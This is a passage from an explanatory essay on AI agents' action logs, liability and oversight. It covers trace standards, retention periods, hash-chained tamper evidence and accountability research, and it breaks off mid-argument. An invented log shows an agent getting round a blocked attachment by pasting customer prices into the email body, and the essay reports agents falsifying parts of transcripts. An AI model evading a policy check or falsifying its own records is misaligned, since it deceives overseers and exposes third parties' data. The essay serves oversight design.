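# Do complete action records of AI agents make liability and oversight easier or harder?

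## What an AI agent's action record contains and who uses it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and ordinary software carries out the choice. Agents send messages, change files, spend money and call other programs, often for long stretches without a person present. Each step passes through a computer, so somebody can store it. An agent's action record is the stored set of its inputs, tool calls, results, approvals and messages, with the time of each and the identities of those involved.

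People want these records for liability and oversight. Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. Oversight means people or systems watching what agents do in order to stop, correct or learn from it. Action records today often contain surprisingly little, and people disagree about whether fuller ones would help with either purpose. Some would record everything. Others argue that complete records overwhelm the people who have to read them and mislead those who read only part. A third group thinks records help only if there are rules about who reads them and for what.

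### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. After a person gives an instruction, the model produces some written reasoning (its "chain of thought") and then outputs a request for a tool, such as a database search or an email program. The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model selects the next step. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another request.

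OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does, gives an example of one turn in its *LLM call examples*. A user asks about the weather in Paris. The model first outputs a request to run a tool called get_weather with Paris as the argument. The application runs the tool, adds the result ("rainy, 57°F") to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then produces the answer.

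The application runs the tool, or the model's provider does if it supplies the tool, but the model itself does not. This affects where someone can later find evidence. The model provider receives the conversation, including whatever the application reports as the tool's result, but does not see what happened in the outside world. The tool's operator sees one request and its own reply. Only the application handles both the full conversation and the exchange with the tool.

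The written reasoning is the easiest part of the record to lose. A sent email remains in a mailbox and a changed file on a disk, whatever the log contains. The reasoning leaves no such trace outside the run, so nobody can recover it if neither the provider nor the application stores the text.

### Traces, spans and the fields that go missing

Developers can keep the full text of a run, called a transcript. More often their monitoring tools produce a trace, which divides the run into linked steps. Each step is recorded as a span, which has a name, a start and end time, a list of fields, and a pointer to the span that started it. The pointers arrange the spans in a tree, and all the spans in the tree share one trace number. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide by a database company, shows the usual structure, with a span for the agent's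 whole run at the top and, beneath it, one span for each request to the model and one for each tool.

Developers largely decide what goes into a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in its April 2026 text, always requires only two fields in the span for running an agent, the type of operation and the name of the model's provider. It also requires an error code if the operation fails. The agent's name and version are included when available. The instructions, input and output messages, and list of available tools are "opt-in", so they are recorded only if someone turns them on. For tool calls, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording the tool's name but make its arguments and result opt-in. With the default settings, a trace can show that an agent used an email tool at 10:02 but not the recipient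 or the text.

OpenTelemetry has decent reasons for not recording prompts and outputs by default. They are bulky and often sensitive, storing them costs money, and engineers who monitor a system's performance should not automatically be able to read its customers' messages. For systems in live use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, with a reference in the span. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, instead records inputs and outputs by default and lets developers turn that off. Whether a log contains the text of a harmful email, which could matter in a lawsuit, may therefore depend on which library a programmer chose.

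Unlike message text, human approval has no field in the April 2026 OpenTelemetry tables for creating an agent, running an agent and running a tool. A developer can add one, but other firms' software will not be set up to read it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that current traces rarely mark retries, fallbacks, approvals or handoffs between agents as distinct phases. This is consistent with the OpenTelemetry tables. The paper argues for better records, though, and its evidence is a comparison of published tools and frameworks, which does not show how common the gap is among firms that run agents.

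Traces can also split when an agent uses another company's tools. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. Greptime explains that unless both sides pass along the same trace number, the agent's operator and the tool's operator end up with separate traces and nothing linking them. OpenTelemetry has had a convention for linking them since version 1.39, but all of its rules for generative AI are still provisional. The project moved those rules to a separate location in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

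### An invented example: the office agent

The log below illustrates a fictional incident at a fictional firm. It expands on a scenario from Nian and colleagues, in which an office agent emails a customer something it should not have. Dana Reyes, a sales manager, has asked the agent to write to a client, Halden Ltd.

| Line | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:07 | Instruction from D. Reyes: "Send Halden Ltd its renewal offer, with prices." |
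| 2 | 10:02:15 | Tool call: customer database, query "renewals, north region". Result: 41 customer records. |
| 3 | 10:02:31 | Tool call: send drafted email to Halden Ltd, price table attached. |
| 4 | 10:02:31 | Policy check: blocked. Reason: "attachment, rule 14". |
| 5 | 10:02:38 | Written reasoning: "The attachment was refused. I will put the table in the body of the email." |
| 6 | 10:02:52 | Tool call: send email to Halden Ltd, price table in body. Held for approval. |
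| 7 | 10:03:01 | Approval: granted by D. Reyes. |
| 8 | 10:03:02 | Result: email sent. |

The price table covers all 41 customers. The next day, Halden Ltd's buyer calls to ask why he has the other 40 customers' prices.

A default trace would hold much less than these eight lines. It would list a database call, a failed email call and a successful one, each with its time, plus the requests to the model in between. It would omit lines 1 and 5 because they are message text, and it would also omit the query, the recipient and the table. Line 4 might survive as an error code, and line 7 would probably not appear. A reader would see an email tool fail once and then work, which is common even when nothing improper has happened.

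A weakness of the tree structure is that nothing in it shows that the table in the email came from the database query. The database call and the email call would probably appear side by side under the same agent run. Nian and colleagues write that a trace shows what each step did, but readers have to infer what the step relied on.

Only lines 4 and 5 of the full log show that there was a retry, and they at least let a reader ask why. The model may have treated rule 14 as a complaint about file formats and fixed the format, or it may have found a way round a rule about customer data.

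### Who holds the record, and for how long

Four parties can hold some or all of this record. The model provider has the conversation that the application sent to the model, which here would cover most of lines 1 to 6. The deployer, the firm that uses the agent, can hold all eight lines if it chose to record them. The tool vendors, the companies that provide the database and the email service, have logs of the calls they received. The user may have a transcript on her computer.

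The table gives default retention periods for some widely used products. The figures for model providers come from OpenAI's November 2026 documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Those for OpenAI's compliance logs come from its help pages, and those for transcripts on the user's machine come from the guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tool vendor examples come from a 2024 version of GitHub's documentation and from Microsoft's terms as kurtsh (2026) quotes them on a personal blog.

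| Holder | Material | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (OpenAI) | Prompts and responses in logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days |
| Model provider (OpenAI) | Stored agents and message threads | Until the customer deletes them |
| Model provider (Anthropic) | Prompts and responses, Fable and Mythos models | 30 days |
| Model provider (Anthropic) | Transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes them |
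| Deployer, through the provider's compliance service (OpenAI) | Compliance logs | 30 days, unless the customer downloads them |
| Deployer, through the provider's compliance service (Anthropic) | Transcripts of sessions on staff computers | 6 years |
| User (Anthropic) | Claude Code transcripts on the user's own machine | 30 days |
| Tool vendor (Microsoft 365, from kurtsh) | Audit records | 180 days; up to a year on the premium tier |
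| Tool vendor (GitHub) | Audit log | 180 days; 7 days for Git events |

Retention periods range from a week to six years and depend more on the product than on any view about evidence. Settings and contracts widen the range further. Some customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic stores no prompts or responses after returning the answer. Conversely, Anthropic may keep material for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as a possible breach of its rules. OpenAI deletes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. OpenAI refers customers to the tool operator's policy for outside tools reached through MCP.

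Even one company's pages can be hard to reconcile. For ordinary API use, a June 2026 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion within 30 days. The November documentation says Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for the Fable and Mythos models. Both can be true, since immediate deletion is also deletion within 30 days. But a lawyer asking for the data on day 20 would still want to know which page describes what Anthropic actually does.

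Who can delete the records also matters. According to OpenAI, each user on ChatGPT Team, a plan for small organisations, decides whether to keep a conversation, while administrators on the Enterprise plan set how long conversations are kept. If Reyes's firm had an arrangement like Team's, the person who approved the email could also delete the conversation that led to it.

If one of the other 40 customers learns of the leak two months later, the provider's abuse logs will have expired under the defaults above, and so will any transcript on Reyes's machine. The email will probably still be in two mailboxes, but the record of how it came to be sent will be gone unless the deployer kept its own copy or had a legal duty to keep one.

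### Two uses that ask different things

Liability is assessed after the event, when a court, an insurer or negotiating lawyers ask who broke which duty and whether that caused the harm. Four terms are central to this assessment, though their details vary between countries.

- **Fault** is a failure to take the care that the law demands, or an intention to do harm.
- **Causation** is the link between the breach and the harm: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the two are closely enough connected for the law to count it.
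- **Defect** means that a product is less safe than people are entitled to expect, in which case its maker can be liable without having been careless.
- **Burden of proof** settles which side must prove a fact, and so which side loses if the evidence leaves the fact open.

In the office example, Reyes's approval of the email nine seconds after the system held it might count as fault. So might her firm's decision to give an agent access to 41 customer files to write one letter. If the price table was too long to take in on the approval screen, a more careful manager might also have approved the email, which would put causation in doubt. A claim against the developer of the model or agent might depend on whether it is a defect for a model to look for another route after a refusal. The burden of proof usually falls on the injured party. The injured parties here are the 40 other customers, who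 hold no part of the record.

Oversight often happens during the run, when a person or program has little time to decide whether to intervene. Line 4 shows oversight by software, and line 7 shows a person's failed attempt at it. Nian and colleagues describe a system called Aegis that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. The check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. An overseer needs the few lines relevant to the next action before the email is sent, while a lawyer needs everything around one email, intact, perhaps years later. A record that serves one of them well can therefore be nearly useless to the other.

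### Complete, true and informative

A complete record includes every action that changed something outside the agent or led to such a change. Completeness is a matter of degree, and Nian and colleagues measure two parts of it separately: the share of relevant actions that are recorded, and the share of necessary fields kept for each of them. A default trace of the office agent does fairly well on the first measure, because it includes all three tool calls and probably lacks only the approval, but it does badly on the second.

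A record is true if it matches what happened. Line 5 is true if the model produced those words at that time, even if they don't reflect what caused the retry. Tamper-evident storage protects the truth of a record by letting a reader detect later changes to an entry, but it cannot supply an entry that nobody made.

A record is informative if a reader can use it to settle the question at hand, so the same record can be informative for one question and useless for another. The text of the email is enough to establish whether Halden Ltd received other customers' prices, even if the other seven lines are missing. But a reader with all eight lines, complete and true, still can't tell whether Reyes read the table before she approved it.

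Nian and colleagues make part of this precise for rules that a machine can check. Take the rule "no customer data leaves the firm without approval from somebody other than the requester". Applying it requires certain fields, including the names of the requester and the approver. A check of the record has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the matter is undecidable. It is undecidable whenever a required field is missing from every step that could have supplied it. The proof is short, and they concede that it is "not a deep result", but it matters in practice. The log above names Reyes as the requester in line 1 and as the approver in line 7, so it shows a violation. If line 7 had read only "approval: granted", the other entries could not have settled whether the agent complied, however many there were.

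A missing line is harder to interpret than a missing field. If line 7 were absent, a reader could not tell whether nobody approved the email or the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open, but suggest that software may have to mark the start and end of every phase so that a reader can tell a skipped approval from an unrecorded one.

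## The case for recording every action

The 40 customers whose prices went to Halden Ltd cannot find out how it happened. Reyes's firm could tell them that she approved an ordinary email and the software did something odd, or that the model's developer is to blame, and they could not check either account. People who want agents to record every action argue from cases like this. Without a record, nobody can establish what the agent did. If the model provider, the deployer and two tool vendors each kept part of the record, each can say the fault lies in a part it didn't handle. If only the deployer kept the full record, it decides which version of events everyone else hears.

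### From visibility to auditability

Chan, Ezell and colleagues made this argument in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), when, by their account, agents still sometimes struggled with simple tasks. They expected agents to improve and wanted "visibility", by which they meant information about who uses agents, where, how and why.

Much of the case for recording every action rests on a comparison with delegating to people. Employers supervise staff, shareholders receive audited accounts and citizens can request government files because people who delegate a task know less about its progress than those doing it. AI agents widen that gap because they can take several consequential steps before a human notices the first.

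Some harms would not show up in any single run of an agent. Chan and colleagues describe a company that instructs an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent reads applications, interviews candidates, makes the final decisions and later assesses the people it hired. If it is biased against some group, no single rejection would reveal the bias, and the worst effects might appear only when somebody compares many companies. To find such harms, investigators would need logs that are kept after the agent stops running and that they can combine across firms.

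The proposal had three parts. Identifiers attached to an agent's requests would let a bank or website know that it is dealing with an agent, and perhaps whose agent it is. Real-time monitoring would catch clear breaches as they happen, without needing a stored log. Activity logs would help investigators later connect what an agent did with the choices of a particular user.

Chan and colleagues wanted the level of detail in records to rise with risk, so that a regulator might demand a log of every action from an agent in a dangerous setting and only summaries elsewhere. They were seriously worried about surveillance, because the log of an agent that handles a person's shopping, letters and money is close to a log of that person's life, and a deployer or a government could abuse it. They suggested giving each reader only as much detail as the reader's purpose requires, and releasing identifiable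 records only for a compelling reason.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, argued more firmly that developers and regulators should prioritise visibility, partly because it helps them judge whether their ways of governing agents work. By 2026, official and industry guidance commonly listed "auditability" among its principles for agents. This usually requires that authorised people can reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. Deployers should protect those logs, because logs full of customer data are a target for theft. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software must keep an unbroken record across all of them.

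### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues state this position most precisely. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and they try to define what an auditor would need to reach a defensible verdict. Their verdict has five parts, written V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and each part depends on a separate condition. The table applies them to the office agent.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | From the full office log | From a default trace |
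|---|---|---|---|
| s: the action | Action recoverability | Email with 41 customers' prices sent to Halden Ltd | An email tool ran |
| c: its context | Lifecycle coverage | Second attempt, after a block and an approval | One failed call, then one that worked |
| ν: comply or violate | Policy checkability | Violation: Reyes both requested and approved | Undecidable |
| r: who was responsible | Responsibility attribution | Email tool, agent, Reyes | Email tool, agent |
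| σ: protection of the record | Evidence integrity | Depends on storage | Depends on storage |

Nian and colleagues assess action recoverability with their two measures of completeness. Coverage is the share of relevant actions recorded, and fidelity is the average share of needed fields kept for each recorded action. Suppose the office run has four relevant actions: the database query, two attempts to send the email, and the approval. A default trace that lacks only the approval has a coverage of 3/4. Suppose also that each call needs its tool, time, arguments and result. The trace has the tool and time of each call, plus an error code that serves as the result of the blocked one. Its fidelity is then (2/4 + 3/4 + 2/4) ÷ 3, or about 58%. The missing 42% includes the recipient and the prices, the details the 40 customers care about.

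To assess lifecycle coverage, the auditor counts the phases of the run that the record covers and measures how much of the run falls into the gaps. The auditor needs both numbers because a record that covers nine phases in ten may omit one step or a thousand. In the office run, the important phases are the block, the retry and the approval. Without a record of them, an auditor cannot tell whether an email was ordinary or a way around a rule.

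A log fails policy checkability when it lacks a field that a rule depends on, such as the approver's name. Under this scheme, no log would be enough to check a rule like "do not disclose information that could identify a customer", because applying it takes judgement. Nian and colleagues leave such rules for future work, though a customer's complaint may well depend on one.

They also measure the delay between a violation and when an auditor could detect it from the record. In the office case that delay is close to zero, because line 7 lists Reyes as the approver and the log therefore contained proof of the breach as soon as the email left at 10:03:02. But the firm only found out the next day, from Halden's buyer. A firm can score perfectly on this measure even if nobody opens the log.

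Assigning responsibility for an action requires a chain of records from the component that carried it out back to the person who started it. That chain breaks easily when agents delegate. If the office agent had passed the email to a second agent, which then used another company's add-on, an ordinary log might show only the second agent's call. One draft submitted to the IETF, the body that sets technical standards for the internet, would have each party's software pass along the context that links a user's intent to the eventual action. Even an unbroken chain would leave out whoever gave the agent access to 41 customers' files, and that person may matter to a court.

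All of this assumes that nobody has altered the log. If Reyes can edit line 7 and replace her name with her manager's, the verdict changes from violation to compliance, and the other four conditions still appear to hold. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of integrity:

- **Level 0:** no protection, so anyone with access can change entries unnoticed.
- **Level 1:** append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones.
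- **Level 2:** hash-chained entries, each mathematically tied to the one before.
- **Level 3:** signed entries, which an outsider can check without trusting the system that produced them.

Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident records of any kind.

Their argument that an auditor needs all five conditions is persuasive, since for each condition it is easy to think of a log that fails only that one. They do not formally prove that the five are sufficient. A bigger problem for anyone using the scheme is that they let each deployer set the passing scores, with no guidance on how high to set them.

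### Evidence of need and cost

Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of results, all from tools that members of the team built.

To show that the problem is real, the paper uses a scan of the code of six prominent open-source agent projects. The scanner reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept the model's input without checking it. The scan is only indirect evidence about auditability, based on the plausible reasoning that developers who skip basic security are unlikely to have built trustworthy records. The count also deserves some caution. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, but automatic sorting marked 615 of them as likely false alarms, mostly because they concerned privileges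 that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose.

The evidence on delay is better. The Aegis checkpoint delays a typical tool call by 8.3 milliseconds and 99% of calls by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Few users would notice, since a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It also writes a signed, hash-chained log entry for each call, allowed or blocked. This gives Nian and colleagues a decent answer to people who would rather stop bad actions than study them later, because a checkpoint that can block an action is also a good place to record it. But Aegis captures only part of the chain of delegation behind a call, and the 8.3 milliseconds do not include the time people spend approving actions or reading the log.

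Their remaining experiment tests what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Before the agents write anything, the researchers set up each one so that its choice of words carries a faint statistical pattern tied to a secret key. Someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage, even if the names and the breaks between turns are missing. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. In a harder test, with every agent identifier removed, it scored 21% to 24% on attribution by agent, while rival methods scored 4% at most. An auditor could perhaps learn from this who drafted the price table, but not whether anyone approved sending it. The method also requires preparing the agents in advance, and a firm willing to do that could keep a log instead.

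Nobody has yet combined these components. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully audited even one deployed system, and they examined no commercial ones.

In reply to complaints about cost and privacy, they concede that firms can record selectively and can redact or encrypt what they keep. Chan and colleagues would likewise adjust the detail to the risk. Both groups therefore want a complete account of the actions that matter outside the agent, with enough detail for somebody else to check them, rather than a record of everything.

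### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

The two highest levels of integrity use standard cryptographic tools. A hash function turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text that matches. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces fingerprints usually written as 64 characters.

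In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here are the last three lines of the office log as a chain, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous entry's fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10:02:52, email to Halden Ltd held for approval | none | 7c1e |
| 7 | 10:03:01, approval granted by D. Reyes | 7c1e | 4a90 |
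| 8 | 10:03:02, email sent | 4a90 | e25b |

The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from everything in the entry, including the previous entry's fingerprint. So it calculates 4a90 from the words "approval granted by D. Reyes", the time, and the previous fingerprint, 7c1e.

Suppose Reyes changes the name in entry 7 to her manager's. An auditor recalculates the fingerprint of entry 7 and gets b813. Entry 8 still contains the original fingerprint, 4a90, so somebody must have altered the log. To hide the change, Reyes would have to write b813 into entry 8, which would change entry 8's own fingerprint. In a longer log, she would have to update every later entry too.

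If Reyes controls the whole log, however, she can do that in a moment with a computer. A digital signature makes this much harder. The recording software holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. It combines the fingerprint of each new entry with the secret key to produce a signature, which it stores with the entry. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature and entry belong together, but only the holder of the secret key can produce a new signature, so Reyes could calculate the fingerprint b813 but not sign it.

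Signatures don't help if the person rewriting the log also has the key, as the firm itself might. In that case, someone outside the firm needs a copy of a recent fingerprint. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a system that groups events into batches and posts a fingerprint of each batch to a public blockchain, where the firm cannot change it. They then tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last entry because no later entry carried that entry's fingerprint. Batch fingerprints exposed all the edits and deletions.

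An operator can fork a log by keeping two versions, each internally consistent, and showing them to different people. Comparing the logs with the published fingerprints exposed all ten forks, while the chain and the batches exposed none. At projected fees, publishing the fingerprints would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events in batches of 100. Bindschaedler and colleagues think publication is worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a firm's internal audits.

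They also specify what an entry should contain: the proposed action, the rules that software checked, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the software versions, and who delegated the task. They deliberately leave out the model's written reasoning because it differs between models, it may contain private material, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. Fixed fields make a long log much easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the proper field returned just that one. The researchers planted the incident and wrote the queries themselves, so investigators of a real incident may not do as well.

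### What a sealed log leaves open

A hash chain can show that an entry has not changed since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true. If a colleague clicked "approve" on Reyes's unlocked laptop, the log will contain her name and the chain will preserve the mistake. An intruder who takes over the recording machine can also add false entries with valid links and signatures, and Bindschaedler and colleagues claim to protect only what the system recorded before the break-in. Signing an old log doesn't help either because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a late signature cannot reveal earlier changes.

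A chain also cannot reveal an action that was never recorded. If the office agent had sent a second email by a route that bypassed the recorder, the remaining entries would still link up without a gap. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest that hardware able to prove to outsiders which software it is running could make such a bypass harder, but they have not built this.

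*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) addresses part of the problem by specifying when software must write an entry. It is another IETF draft, which Sharif submitted as an individual, and it has no formal standing as a standard. Sharif is concerned that a log written after the event can mention a safety check without proving that the check came before the action. The August version therefore requires the software to record a refusal before the action would have run. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, every action that changes something outside the agent needs two entries, one for the authorisation beforehand and one for the result. An auditor who found an authorisation with no result after it would at least know where to look.

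Sharif's format also shows that a well-sealed log can be uninformative. To protect privacy, it bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores only their fingerprints, so the email to Halden Ltd would appear as 64 characters. If the firm kept the email in a separate system, as the draft allows, the fingerprint could confirm that it was the one the agent sent. Without that copy, nobody could recover the prices from the fingerprint.

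### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

Agents can falsify a log, as can people who edit it afterwards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluator METR, found that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained parts that agents had falsified, always on a small scale. This is a problem for anyone who treats a transcript as the record of what happened, because a hash chain would preserve the false parts along with the rest.

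Advocates of recording reply that an agent should never be able to write its own record. In the March 2026 version of Sharif's draft, the agent signed entries with its own key. The August version treats an agent's own log as weaker evidence, because the agent could omit or alter entries without anyone outside detecting it. Except at the two lowest levels of trust, it recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway that all of the agent's requests must pass through, write the entries and sign them with a different key. Another IETF draft, AGTP-LOG, has the platform that operates the log sign every statement, so the agent never has the key it would need to forge one.

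The reply works well for tool calls, because a gateway records the request that passed through it, regardless of what the agent later writes. It works less well for written reasoning, which the model itself produces, so a recorder can only copy it accurately.

Even when the recorder is separate from the agent, the deployer usually still runs it. Sharif writes that an independent component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That may be true of the software, but the firm running it could have a strong incentive after an expensive mistake. The draft recommends keeping a second, append-only copy controlled by someone other than the agent's operator, and regularly comparing the two. It suggests that an outside auditor or a compliance team could keep this copy, but a compliance team at Reyes's firm would not be independent of the firm.

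The tool vendors are more independent. Chan and colleagues noted that vendors have their own reasons to keep logs, such as preventing abuse of their services. If the office agent had sent a second email that never reached the firm's recorder, the email service would probably have an entry for it. An investigator who compared the two logs before the vendor's copy expired would then find the missing email.

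## The case that complete records mislead or burden

Suppose Reyes's firm does everything that advocates of recording ask. A separate component writes all eight lines of the office log, seals them and sends a copy to someone outside the firm. Critics of transparency would still doubt that this helps the other 40 customers much. Most of these critics were writing before AI agents, about government software, aircraft and factories, and they worry more about what people do with a record than about gaps in it. Their work supports four independent arguments.

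### Too much to read

The simplest argument is about time.

1. The people who review a record have a fixed number of hours.
2. A longer record does not give them more.
3. An entry that nobody reads cannot help anybody stop or judge an action.
4. So the longer the record, the smaller the share that people read, and the likelier they are to miss the entry that matters.

Say the firm's agents send 500 letters a day, with eight log lines for each, and a reviewer has time for 200 lines. She reads 5% of the record, or 2.5% if the firm logs twice as many lines per letter.

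Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of transparency as a way of holding software to account. One is that an organisation can disclose so much that the important parts get lost. This can happen by accident or on purpose, as when an organisation answers a request for its records with hundreds of reams of printed paper. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, expect much the same problem for people who try to check automated decisions about themselves, because automation is meant to handle very many cases very fast. *Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience for the disclosures.

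The fall from 5% to 2.5%, however, applies only to lines that both versions of the log contain. A reviewer with a default trace cannot read line 5 at all, because the trace omits it. Extra detail therefore does harm only when most of it is useless.

An advocate of full recording would also reply that nobody has to read the whole log. If one of the 40 customers complains, an investigator can go straight to 10:02. Software can check every entry against a simple rule, such as one that forbids the same person from both requesting and approving an email. These are good answers, but both methods need a complaint or a rule to start from, and a harm that nobody has noticed may have neither. The time it takes to read a log is a problem for firms that rely on people to read along as agents work, but it is no reason to discard the log. How much of this work software can take over is an empirical question.

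### Whoever picks the extract

Even when somebody does read the log, other people will usually see only part of it.

1. Courts, boards and newspapers judge from extracts, because few people will sit through a whole record.
2. Different extracts from one true record can support different accounts of who was at fault.
3. The person who chooses the extract often has a stake in the answer, or starts looking only after something has gone wrong.
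4. So the verdict depends partly on who does the choosing.

The firm could show a judge an accurate extract, lines 6 to 8, in which the system holds an email and Reyes approves it. Her lawyer could show an equally accurate one, lines 3 to 5, in which the agent is refused and tries another route.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had limited control over the system. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

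One of her cases concerns video extracts. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Within days, websites and television channels were looping two clips from the car's cameras, one of the road ahead and one of the driver glancing down into her lap. Coverage shifted towards the driver, and the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Two months after the crash, federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. The driver's conduct was still in question, because she may have been streaming video. But viewers could not have learned anything about the software from either clip.

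A fuller record does not always prevent this. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, and searchers recovered its flight recorders two years later. The official French report described a chain of causes, including speed sensors blocked by ice, confusing feedback from the aircraft's systems, poor training and the crew's mistakes. American headlines focused on the pilots. CNN did not mention until the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part, though not yet on this plane.

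An agent's log could shift blame onto whoever clicks "approve", even for failures that person had little power to prevent. Reyes is the only person named in the office log. Line 7 records the time of her click to the second, but no line records how much of the price table fitted on her screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who handles 300 agent proposals a day, which allows 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. It treats that reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed. It also notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews its actions.

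Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, rather than legal liability, though she suspects that these perceptions can influence formal findings. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to its software and manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had been at work for months before the press took up the story.

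Advocates of recording can cite that case too, because it suggests that blame falls more fairly when somebody has had time to examine the evidence. They would add that people also choose extracts from thin records, and that a thin record gives the other side nothing to use in reply. If Reyes's lawyer can get all eight lines, the firm's choice of three does much less damage. The argument is therefore about access and the order in which people see the evidence. It may even favour recording more, such as what was on the approver's screen.

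### A reason not to look

The next argument concerns discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and data from the other.

1. In discovery, a firm may have to hand over the records it holds.
2. Records that show an agent misbehaving, or staff who knew about it, can make the firm more likely to lose.
3. Firms avoid producing evidence against themselves when the law lets them.
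4. So the more useful records are in court, the more reason firms have to keep few of them, or to keep them and not look.

If Reyes's firm reviews its logs every week and finds that agents often try another route after a refusal, the next injured customer can argue that the firm knew about the problem. A firm that never reviewed its logs can at least claim it didn't know. Whether firms avoid reviewing logs for this reason depends on how the legal risk compares with what they would lose by letting the same mistake happen again.

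There is good evidence that people hide useful things from those who might hold them against them, although it comes from a factory, not the courts. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a mobile phone plant in southern China designed so that managers could see everything. He had three students take jobs on the assembly lines, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Experienced workers taught the students quicker ways of doing the job, and told them to switch back to the official method whenever a manager came into view. One trick with bar-code stickers was at least four times faster than the approved way. The man in charge of one line's whiteboard wrote down 240 every hour, whatever the computer showed, so the board always displayed perfect figures.

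Bernstein then ran an experiment at the plant, which by this time mostly made wireless data cards on about 16 similar lines, each with a day crew and a night crew. He picked two lines at random and hung curtains around them for five months. Average output on those lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free devices an hour, while output on the other lines fell from 219 to 218. The curtained lines therefore gained about 25 devices an hour relative to the others, or 11.5% of the starting rate. The estimated gain is smaller, about 15 to 17 devices an hour, in models that account for lasting differences between individual lines. The night crews also improved, even though they thought the curtains were there for the day shift, so the workers probably did not speed up merely because they felt studied. In interviews, workers said they could now fix small problems at once, try out ideas before having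 to defend them, and stop wasting effort on looking obedient.

Two lines are a small sample, and the result is easy to misapply to records. The factory's computers kept counting output and faults behind the curtains, which is how analysts noticed the improvement about a month later. So the workers did better with fewer people watching them, while the electronic record continued. But the computers recorded results, while a complete action record is closer to a film of every hand movement, which is what the workers had been hiding. An office employee might hide work in a similar way by giving a delicate task to an agent that the firm's recorder does not cover.

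Advocates of complete records would reply that recording should be compulsory and automatic, because a gateway that logs every request doesn't rely on people, who may tidy up their account of events. They can also point to the law on spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party should have kept. Kroll and colleagues note that an American court may presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to a party that failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and meant to deprive the other side of it. This deters firms from deleting logs, but it does much less to make them create logs or read them.

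Of the four arguments, this one does count against recording itself, because if it is right, demanding better evidence will produce less of it. But the firm has this reason to avoid looking only if the log could be used in a lawsuit, and a log that couldn't be used that way wouldn't help the 40 customers if they sued.

### Steps without reasons

The last argument grants that the record is complete, honest and carefully read.

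1. An action record lists what an agent did and in what order.
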